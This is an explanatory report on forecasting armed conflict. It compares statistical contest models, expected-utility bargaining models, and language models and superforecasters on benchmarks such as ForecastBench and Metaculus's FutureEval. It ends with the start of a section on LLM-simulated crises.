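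Two further measures correct for some of the CRPS's weaknesses. The log score groups tolls into ranges, such as 101 to 250 deaths, and depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the range containing the actual toll. The interval score rewards a narrow range of likely tolls but adds 20 penalty points for every death by which the actual toll falls outside it. A committee of four, including a German foreign ministry official and a former UN humanitarian official, was to judge the entries on these scores and on qualities such as originality.

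The organisers also scored several simple rules as benchmarks. One, called Conflictology, treats a country's monthly death tolls over the past year as 12 equally likely outcomes for each future month. If nobody died in nine of those months and 40, 60 and 100 people died in the other three, it forecasts a 75% chance of no deaths and a one-in-twelve chance of each of the other tolls. The table gives each rule's CRPS at country level.

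| Benchmark | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.02 | 120.97 | 53.54 | 56.84 |
| Latest known month repeats | 9.48 | 131.02 | 678.96 | 158.16 |
| Conflictology | 9.15 | 124.00 | 50.36 | 49.36 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 22.46 | 120.25 | 52.72 | 56.17 |

In 2019, when wars mostly continued as before, Conflictology's error was 60% lower than that of a forecast of no deaths anywhere. In 2022 it did slightly worse than that forecast. The "latest month" rule probably scored so badly in 2023 because the war in northern Ethiopia had ended. Its forecast for 2023 repeated the death tolls of October 2022, when that war was close to its deadliest and days from a peace agreement. Conflictology also used that month, but as one of twelve possibilities.

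### Results on the true future window

In February 2025, with at least four months of the window left, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading at both country and grid level. Two fairly simple statistical models came closest at country level. In David Randahl and Johan Vegelius's model, countries move between defined states of conflict with fixed probabilities. Patrick Brandt's is a regression based on each country's own past deaths. At grid level, the tree models from Munich came next.

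Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models ranked first among all contributions at grid level by the end of the window. The contest's organisers use "contributions" to mean the teams' entries, not the benchmarks, so this ranking does not show that the tree models overtook Conflictology. The February standings at country level are only a partial result, since one large war could have changed the order in the remaining months.

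The test years give a better idea of the margins. The table compares the main tree model with the benchmark that performed best at grid level each year. This comparison is demanding because nobody could have known in advance which benchmark would do best.

| Year | Tree model (CRPS) | Best benchmark (CRPS) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
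| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 4% |

The model scored best every year, but its lead almost vanished in 2021 and 2022, when a few cells with enormous death tolls dominated the average. A model that missed those cells would have scored badly even if it had forecast every other cell perfectly. Mittermaier and colleagues found that a year's average score rises almost exactly in line with the number of deaths, so it mainly reflects how violent the year was, and comparisons are informative only within the same year.

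They also used simulated data to check whether such small leads matter. They started with perfect forecasts and moved some of the predicted violence to the wrong cells. The score worsened by 0.018 to 0.027 for each additional 10% of violent cell-months they misplaced. Their average lead over the best benchmark was 0.007, equivalent to about three or four more correct forecasts per hundred violent cell-months. They conclude that the improvement is real, and its consistency across six years makes luck an unlikely explanation. It is still a small gain for a commander or an aid agency choosing where to send people.

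The tree model's gain came from countries with violence. Among those with any deaths in a given year, it had the best average rank of the six methods compared. Across all countries it placed only fifth on the CRPS, because about half had no violence and the model always assigns violence a small probability. This slightly worsens its score for each peaceful country, while the benchmarks usually forecast peace with certainty and get a perfect score.

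### Recent violence against richer data

Conflictology's lead fits a broader argument by Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*. They compared complex models with autoregressive ones, which forecast the future only from recent values of the same quantity. A simple autoregressive model for a country might be:

deaths next month = 5 + 0.6 × deaths this month + 0.2 × deaths last month

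A simple model can forecast conflict deaths by averaging the counts from recent months. If there were 100 deaths this month and 50 last month, the forecast is 75. Chadefaux and Schincariol tested such models across several countries and specifications, and found that they matched or beat more complex ones. Adding structural information, such as a country's wealth or political system, often made little difference and sometimes made forecasts worse.

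They explain this by how wars develop. An attack prompts a reprisal, violence comes in bursts, and each side adapts to what the other has just done. Slow-moving conditions matter less on this timescale. A country's poverty may help explain why it has wars, but it changes little from month to month, so it cannot help much in forecasting which month will be worse. Extra variables also give a model more chances to pick up coincidences in past data that do not recur.

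The finding could also mean that the other data are bad. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that many countries have no monthly or local figures on the economy or politics, the figures often arrive too late to use, and governments sometimes falsify them. They add that past violence probably stands in for causes that nobody has measured. If a militia's grievances lead to attacks, for example, a model that uses only data on attacks indirectly captures some of the effect of those grievances. A history-only model can therefore win a forecasting contest even when other causes matter a lot, and better data on those causes might change the result.

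An earlier VIEWS contest gives some support to complex models. Fifteen teams forecast changes in the number of deaths from October 2020 to March 2021 (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022, *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*). *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) concluded that complex models with hundreds of parameters were perhaps the best individual tools available. Combining all the entries gave a forecast significantly better than the average entry. In their later article, however, Hegre and colleagues acknowledge that on common measures most of the models scored worse than a rule that always forecast no change. Both findings can be true if a few complex models did well and many did badly, but a buyer choosing one product would need to know how that product had performed.

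Since then, several groups have reported gains from new methods, though many of these also rely mainly on past violence. HydraNet, a neural network by Simon Polichinel von der Maase of VIEWS, processes monthly maps of deaths much as image software processes film frames. He reported that it performed better than existing systems with conflict history as its only input. Randahl and Vegelius also entered a version of their model based on a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method that let them replace fixed states of conflict with a continuous scale. The version that came close to the lead in February 2025 was their simpler one.

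ShapeFinder, which Thomas Schincariol, Hannah Frank and Thomas Chadefaux entered in the contest, searches history for sequences of deaths with a similar shape and averages what happened next. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a version of it with VIEWS's own system on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS's forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence, with more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells. ShapeFinder forecast that many deaths in 8 cells, and 7 cells actually had that many. This is a single example, and the similar totals don't show that ShapeFinder identified the right cells.

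The tree models used all the data VIEWS supplied, so their lead over the history-based benchmarks could come from the additional data or from better use of the history. Complex models are also hard to explain to the people who must act on them. Canada's defence department and armed forces launched their own contest in 2024, with VIEWS as a technical partner, and asked for machine-generated explanations along with forecasts of deaths.

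### The hard problem of new wars

Even a model that clearly beat the benchmarks might be of little use for warning of new wars. Countries with recent fighting are very likely to see more of it, so they are easy to identify as dangerous. Countries that have been at peace for years rarely have an outbreak, and when they do, there is no recent violence to warn of it. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting these outbreaks the hard problem of conflict prediction.

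Suppose that 30 of 200 countries are at war. Over the next year, 3 of these wars end, and 2 of the 170 peaceful countries go to war. A forecaster who says that nothing will change is right about 195 countries, or 97.5%, but misses both new wars. Conflictology, the rule that was leading the contest in February 2025, also cannot forecast a new war, because it gives a country no chance of any deaths after 12 months without them.

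Where people died during the contest helps explain this. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) gives death tolls for August 2024 to July 2025, which overlaps the contest's window by 11 months. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, Israel and the Palestinian territories 17,427, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 14,537 and Sudan 10,506. All these wars were under way when the teams' data ended in April 2024, so a model could do well by estimating how they would continue, without predicting any new war.

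Mueller and Rauh used a program to sort millions of newspaper articles by topic, then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to relate changes in a country's coverage to later violence. Reporting on political tension may increase before anyone dies, so a model can use it to distinguish between peaceful countries whose conflict records look the same. Mueller and Rauh found that news coverage improved forecasts in these hard cases. They also argued that wars do so much damage that preventive action can be worthwhile even if most warnings are false.

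Their group entered the VIEWS contest with a model that combined past violence with 15 topics drawn from over six million articles. PRIO did not name it among the leaders in February 2025. But a contest scored on deaths in every country gives little weight to the few outbreaks where news should help most, so this result is weak evidence about the model's value as a warning system. To test that, researchers would need to score the models only on countries that had been at peace for years. There are perhaps a few such outbreaks a year, so it would take a long time to distinguish skill from luck.

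Forecasts for individual grid cells have a similar problem. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, Mittermaier and colleagues' model gave a more than 99% chance of no deaths in 2018, but a significant number of people died. In other cells it forecast a noticeable risk because there was fighting nearby, but nothing happened. Like other systems, it is better at identifying where violence will happen than when. Even in cells where it estimated the general level of violence well, its forecasts rarely rose and fell with the number of deaths.

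### Expected-utility models of political decisions

None of these models represents what leaders want. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, has tried to forecast decisions from leaders' aims since the early 1980s, and he has made the best-known claim that a computer can predict political choices. He starts by interviewing experts on the country concerned. They list every person or group with influence over a decision and give each one three numbers: where their preferred outcome falls on a scale, how much power they have, and how much they care about the issue.

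For example, a government might choose its response to a border attack on a scale from 0 (no response) to 100 (full invasion).

| Player | Preferred outcome | Power | How much they care | Weight (power × care) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance minister | 10 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| President | 40 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Defence minister | 80 | 60 | 1.0 | 60 |

The weights add up to 170. Lining up the players from 10 to 80, the halfway point of 85 falls within the president's share, so the first forecast is 40, perhaps a limited air strike. The program then simulates bargaining. Each player works out whether it is worth pressing each of the others to change position. In simplified form, the expected value of a challenge is

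(1 − s) × G + s × [p × G − (1 − p) × L],

where s is how much the rival cares, p is the challenger's chance of winning a confrontation, G is the gain if the rival gives way and L is the loss if the challenger is beaten. With p = 0.4 and both G and L equal to 10, challenging a rival who cares only moderately (s = 0.5) is worth 4, so the player does it. If the rival cares as much as possible (s = 1), the value is −2 and the player leaves the rival alone. Players shift position after each round, and the program stops when further bargaining would gain them little.

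One of the model's successes was a forecast, published by Bueno de Mesquita in 1984, that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini. When Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani president. Supporters often cite a CIA finding that the model was right about 90% of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who worked with Policon, a version of the model that the agency applied to issues in more than 30 countries during the 1980s.

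Feder reported that the agency's traditional analysis was also right about 90% of the time, which makes Policon's often-quoted success rate less impressive. He claimed that Policon was more precise, hitting the exact outcome about twice as often. That would be a valuable improvement, but outsiders cannot check it without a full list of the forecasts, their dates and the rules for counting one as correct. The forecasts also lacked probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or test their calibration. A 90% success rate means little without a baseline, because many policy disputes end the way most observers expected.

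It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the bargaining calculations. The experts who supply the numbers already know who matters and what they want, and writing this down systematically may produce most of the accuracy. When researchers compared several bargaining models on European Union decisions, an average of the players' positions, weighted by power and interest, predicted the outcomes at least as well as most of the elaborate models. In the example above, that average is about 51.

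The method suits disputes that develop over weeks or months, with known participants whose positions experts can learn. In a sudden crisis, the president may not yet have a position, and the most important players may belong to a hostile government that hides what it wants. The model cannot overcome the secrecy that Fearon described, because it relies on experts' estimates. If the experts misjudge how much a foreign leader cares about the issue, the model's answer will be wrong.

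### Individual outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge

Individual outcomes are hard to predict even when nobody is hiding anything. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, which researchers had collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers held back some outcomes for scoring.

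The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Despite using large amounts of data and sophisticated methods, they predicted only slightly better than a basic regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

The comparison with conflict has limits. The teams were forecasting six years ahead and had no information about the years in between, whereas a government in a crisis receives new reports every hour. But the teams had thousands of similar cases to learn from and no adversary trying to mislead them. Their results are a reason to doubt that detailed files on a leader would be enough to forecast that leader's decisions.

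### Monthly risk and decisions within hours

Forecasts of risk over months suit users who plan months ahead. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with VIEWS on a system that would use conflict forecasts to release money before a food crisis develops. A defence ministry could use the same forecasts to decide which embassies need evacuation plans or where to send more analysts. These uses do not require knowing the day fighting will start, and a small improvement over predictions based on last year's pattern is worth having if it costs little. In a statement from PRIO, Håvard Hegre of VIEWS described its forecasts for 2026 as "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties", because diplomacy and outside intervention can change the course of a conflict.

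India and Pakistan had a short armed conflict during the period the contest covered. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025, India launched strikes on Pakistan on 7 May, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. The teams' final forecasts for May used year-old data. A model with fresh data might have raised its forecast after the attack, but the teams had to forecast only how many people would die in each country or cell over the whole month, not whether India would strike, what Pakistan would hit in return or whether both would stop. Many different sequences of decisions could have produced the same total, including some that came much closer to nuclear war.

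Dividing the forecast into shorter periods would not solve this. Suppose a model correctly gives a 20% chance of fighting between two states in a 30-day month. Spread evenly over 720 hours, that is about 0.03% per hour. But almost all of the risk may fall within a few hours after a bombing or a misread radar signal, when the hourly chance could be hundreds of times higher. Monthly records of deaths do not identify those hours in advance, and even if a model predicted the records perfectly, that would not show it could forecast what a leader will order during those hours.

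## Language models and human forecasters on live geopolitical questions

The conflict models in those contests work mostly from tables of past deaths, so they cannot use news of a mobilisation order or a recalled ambassador until the effects appear in the figures. People can use such news immediately, and so can language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and reason in words. Since 2024, researchers have compared the two by asking both for the probabilities of future events and checking their answers against the outcomes. By the second half of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate on average as the best human forecasters. However, accuracy varied considerably around those averages, and few of the questions resembled a decision in a crisis.

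### The human yardstick

From the mid-1980s to 2003, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most of his questions offered three outcomes, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts gave each outcome a probability, and Tetlock collected more than 82,000 of these in total.

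In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the average expert forecast slightly less accurately than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. Events that experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Simple statistical rules that extended recent trends comfortably beat the experts. The better experts drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily. Those who explained everything with one big theory did worse, especially on long-range questions in their own field.

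In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a four-year tournament to test whether better methods would improve forecasts. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast about 500 questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile by a set date. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive either about an hour of training in probability or none. Training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and teams were about 23% more accurate than individuals. The project's combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

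Each year the project moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, which luck alone would not explain. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were 100 days ahead. The often-repeated claim that they also beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30% comes from comparing the project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Some of that gap may be due to the method rather than the forecasters.

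### ForecastBench and its competitors

Questions with known answers are a poor test of a language model's forecasting, because the answers may be in its training data. *ForecastBench* (2024), a paper by Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, introduced a benchmark made only of questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are due. The benchmark draws new questions every day from nine sources.

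Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as ACLED's conflict data, share prices and economic statistics. The rest are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites where people have already put a probability on the event. The benchmark converts Brier scores to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

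Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, explains that a score of 100 is perfect and a score of 50 is equivalent to an uninformed guess, such as always answering 50%.

In July 2026 the top AI entry came from a company called Cassi AI. Its system could handle a question such as "Will India and Pakistan exchange fire across their border before 1 March?" in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how often the two armies have exchanged fire in recent years and whether either has moved troops this week, and writes search queries for each.
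2. The program runs the searches and throws out old or irrelevant results.
3. Several models read what is left and make their own forecasts.
4. Another model compares their reasoning and settles on a final probability.

The searches supply news published after the models were trained, and using several models reduces the effect of one model's mistake. Much of the rest of the method is ordinary forecasting practice. The forecasting website Metaculus tells its own bots to write down the time left until the outcome is known, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario that would lead to each answer. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly.

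Such systems are fast and cheap. The blogger Scott Alexander asked one about the future of the common cold for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The answer took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), mainly because the systems can do so much research. People often rely on intuition because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI agent can look up a base rate for almost every part of a question. To answer one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

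### The parity result of July 2026

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that it could not statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's figure means that if its system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would put it at least this far behind about 41% of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

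The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, but failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. In the early results for dataset questions, however, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

Progress had been quicker than most people expected. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) had reported a system on a par with superforecasters. Yet in an expert survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster still expected AI to take until 2028 to beat the benchmark, and the median expert expected it to take until 2030.

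### Objections to the benchmark

The most persistent critic is Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' work. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the AI systems were compared with a static set of human forecasts. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work.

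The AI systems answered different questions from the superforecasters, up to two years later, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved and the market scored 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi had a slightly better adjusted score of −0.0220 on its own questions. This comparison is fair only if beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2026 as in 2024.

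The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. This supports the method in general, but it cannot show that the markets stayed equally hard to beat. The number of attempts also matters because, as one superforecaster pointed out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck.

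Another objection is that the systems may be copying market prices, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), calculates the score that copying would get on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
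| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than a coin flip, and when given the price, they still did worse than if they had repeated it. These models lack the search tools of the leading entries, so the table is better evidence about simple chatbots than about the best systems. But of all 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each did significantly better than the price when tested individually. Dominus considers individual tests fair here because other people had singled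 out these two entries before the analysis.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked "about right". Two competent forecasters with the same news should often agree, so a forecast close to the price does not prove copying. Dominus accepts the institute's claim as stated but objects to how others interpreted it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus, is more critical. It reports that frontier models added almost no information beyond the price across 25 rounds, while superforecasters did add information in the one human round available.

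A forecast that mostly copies the market adds little in a crisis, because a general can look up the market price on a website for free, and a secret decision may have no market to copy. Half of ForecastBench's market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled already.

### A contest with live human opponents

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Metaculus offers a more current comparison in its FutureEval tournament. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters (the Pros) answers some of the same questions as the bots. The organisers hide the Pros' forecasts, so the bots cannot copy them, though the bots may find prices for similar questions elsewhere.

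*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against the Pros. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

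The score uses the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that when the bots gave the right answer a 50% chance, the Pros gave it about 61%. By summer 2026 the typical difference was a fraction of a percentage point and was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

This largely answers the complaint about a frozen baseline, because these people forecast the same events at the same time as the bots. Good Judgment's statement in July that Metaculus's Pros led by a large margin described earlier seasons. But the bots still need to work as a group, since four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in summer 2026, down from nine in the spring.

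The tournament's subject matter is a bigger limitation. Metaculus gives two typical questions from the spring, which asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file by mid-March to sell shares. The tournament includes geopolitics, but only 99 questions in total counted towards the comparison with the Pros that season. The bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are too small to support strong conclusions.

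### Forecasts that combine people and machines

A government does not have to choose between its analysts and a language model. Even a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Call the existing forecast g and the model's forecast f. A combined forecast is then

g + λ × (f − g),

where λ sets how far to move towards the model. If the analysts say 20%, the model says 40% and λ is 0.1, the result is 22%. The best λ depends on past errors. If events happened more often than the analysts expected whenever the model's figure was higher than theirs, λ should be positive. If the model's disagreements had nothing to do with the analysts' errors, λ should be zero, however clever the model sounds.

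Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four fairly old open models, without access to search, on 4,974 questions. The best model had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%, with larger corrections where few people had traded or forecast. The benefit roughly halved when a model was given the existing forecast before making its own. An intelligence service that wants a second opinion from a model should therefore get it before showing the model the service's estimate.

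*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes an even simpler procedure for yes-or-no judgements. A person and a machine decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose all three are right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The first person and the machine are both right in 49% of cases. They disagree in 42%, and the second person gets 70% of those right, so the procedure is right about 78% of the time. A majority vote of three such people would be equally accurate but take more human work.

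Berger and colleagues re-analysed six sets of real decisions, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, and found that the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a human majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The gain shrinks when people and machines make the same mistakes. That is a danger in a crisis, when analysts and models may all depend on the same few news reports.

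### Language models in the opening days of the Iran war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the start of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. All five had finished training before the war. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers. At each moment they gave the models the news published up to then, from 158 articles at the first to 1,787 at the last, and asked for probabilities.

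The score was 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries and targets | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signalling | 7 | 0.67 |
| All | 42 | 0.72 |

The models did well when one physical event led to another. After Qatar stopped producing gas, for example, they gave high probabilities to rising prices and to importers looking for other suppliers. They did badly on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. On average they put the chance at 82%, but it had not happened by the end of the study. Li and colleagues conclude that models predict material consequences better than political intentions. This fits the theory of hidden information,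 since outsiders can see a gas shortage but not a leader's intentions. But the sample is only seven questions, and leaving out the political question with the worst score, on whether bodies such as the EU and the UN would push for negotiations, raises the average score from 0.67 to 0.73.

On the eve of the war, the models gave an average chance of 81% that the United States would strike Iran. When asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, they gave an average of about 52%. GPT-5.4's estimates were 75% and 60%. A government can negotiate one day and bomb the next, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but an adviser who gave both would need to explain how they fit together.

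The scoring is also a problem because the questions gave no deadline. Li and colleagues allowed at least a week for each event to happen and counted anything that had not happened by their cutoff as a "no". They warn that "not yet" does not mean "never", and a model that correctly predicted an event three weeks away could lose marks for it.

Unlike the Brier score, this measure also rewards exaggerated forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, possibly in part because its forecasts were cautious.

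Some answers also seem to have drawn on later news. One question, set on 28 February, asked whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's archived answer lists Iranian strikes on American bases as already reported. It also names Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, whose succession the study's timeline dates to 3 March. Claude had in effect seen the answer, so at least some of the scores are too high. News sites may have updated some pages after their date stamps.

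### Old models that labelled countries

Nemkova (2026) reports a much more negative result in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*. She asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B whether deaths in a country's conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level over a 30-day period. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 cases. She scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a forecaster catches most of the escalations and raises few false alarms.

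| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
| Regression with eleven features | 0.402 |
| Llama, given only country and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, given only country and dates | 0.333 |
| Always "yes" | 0.333 |
| Llama, with recent event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with recent event counts | 0.168 |

The regression used figures such as total deaths, volatility and the recent trend, but not the country's identity. The language models' predictions depended on the country, not the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that English-language media rarely cover, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, and so missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023.

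These models are old, and they had very little information. With only a country and a date, a forecaster can do little more than label the country. Even in the second test, the models saw three months of event counts but no deaths, so they had to guess whether deaths would exceed a threshold they hadn't been given. The regression had the death figures and 968 earlier cases to learn from. Even so, it did not forecast well. In the seven neglected countries, it caught 64% of escalations, but only 29% of its alarms were right, and its F1 of 0.400 was no better than Llama's 0.403.

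Nemkova did not test reasoning models or systems that search the news, so her results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Uneven news coverage is still a risk worth checking for in newer systems. She counted 64 English-language articles for every conflict event in Israel and 0.3 for every one in Myanmar, and a system that searches the news will also find much less about Myanmar. ForecastBench includes questions built on ACLED's data, but its headline scores combine them with questions about weather and share prices. A buyer would want separate scores for the conflict questions in each country.

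### Average accuracy and the questions that matter in a crisis

A system can have a good average score and still fail on the few questions a president cares about most. Suppose it matches the superforecasters on 495 of 500 questions, but on the other five, which concern a government's decision to use force, its Brier score is 0.49 and theirs is 0.25. Its overall average would be only 0.0024 worse than theirs. The margin of uncertainty around Cassi's score on market questions was several times larger than that, so the benchmark could not be used to detect such a failure.

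Forecasts of rare events are hard to evaluate even when they are tested separately. Li and colleagues asked models whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in the Iran war. Claude's forecast was 3%, while those of Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen 3.5 were 15%. Nobody used them, so the forecasts scored 0.97 and 0.85, which both look excellent. Yet a government might act quite differently depending on which figure it believed, and one war cannot show which was closer to the true probability. If one forecaster gave 1% in every such crisis and another gave 5%, it would take about 100 comparable crises to tell with any confidence which was more accurate. After 100, the first would have the better Brier score if fewer than three had led to nuclear use, and the second if more than three had.

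In most tournament questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, nobody is trying to make the forecast wrong. But a government preparing an attack can plant stories in the press that search-based systems read. It can also put its opponent's question to the same commercial system to learn what answer the opponent is likely to get. Superforecasters depend on public information too, so a system that matches their accuracy has not overcome the secrecy that Fearon described.

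Machines have one advantage when deadlines are short, because a system that needs five minutes can produce a new forecast after every report, while a human team may take days. It is less clear whether those revisions would be any good, because the tournaments mostly score single forecasts over weeks or months. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which models changed their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new evidence arrived, though that research tested models from 2025 or before.

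AI systems may also become clearly better forecasters than people. Alexander's post discusses a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that this will not happen in geopolitics, because the best human forecasters are already close to the limit set by chance. The results up to late 2026 fit that prediction, but they would look the same if AI had just reached the human level and were still improving. Alexander expects the question to be settled within a year or two.

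De Neufville points out that decision makers find it hard to know what to do with a single probability, and greater accuracy would not solve that problem. A president considering an air strike needs to know the chance of war with the strike and without it. Only one of those forecasts can be checked against what happens, because the president can't both strike and hold back.

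## Simulated crises with language models as leaders

A simulation can run the same crisis hundreds of times, with and without a strike, while a real president can only do one or the other. This is very attractive in a field with so few real cases. Games with human players are slow and expensive to repeat, so researchers have begun using language models to play leaders. For *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers.

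A simulated crisis counts as a forecast only if its players choose as the real people would, or at least make each choice about as often. Running the simulation more times does not correct a difference between the two. Suppose a government would use a nuclear weapon in 2% of crises of a certain kind, and the model playing that government does so in 20%. After 1,000 runs, the designers know the model's rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, but it is still ten times too high. As a forecast, 20% has an expected Brier score of (0.20 − 0.02)² + 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.052, compared with 0.020 for a forecast of 2%. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to a butcher weighing a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

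### Early experiments

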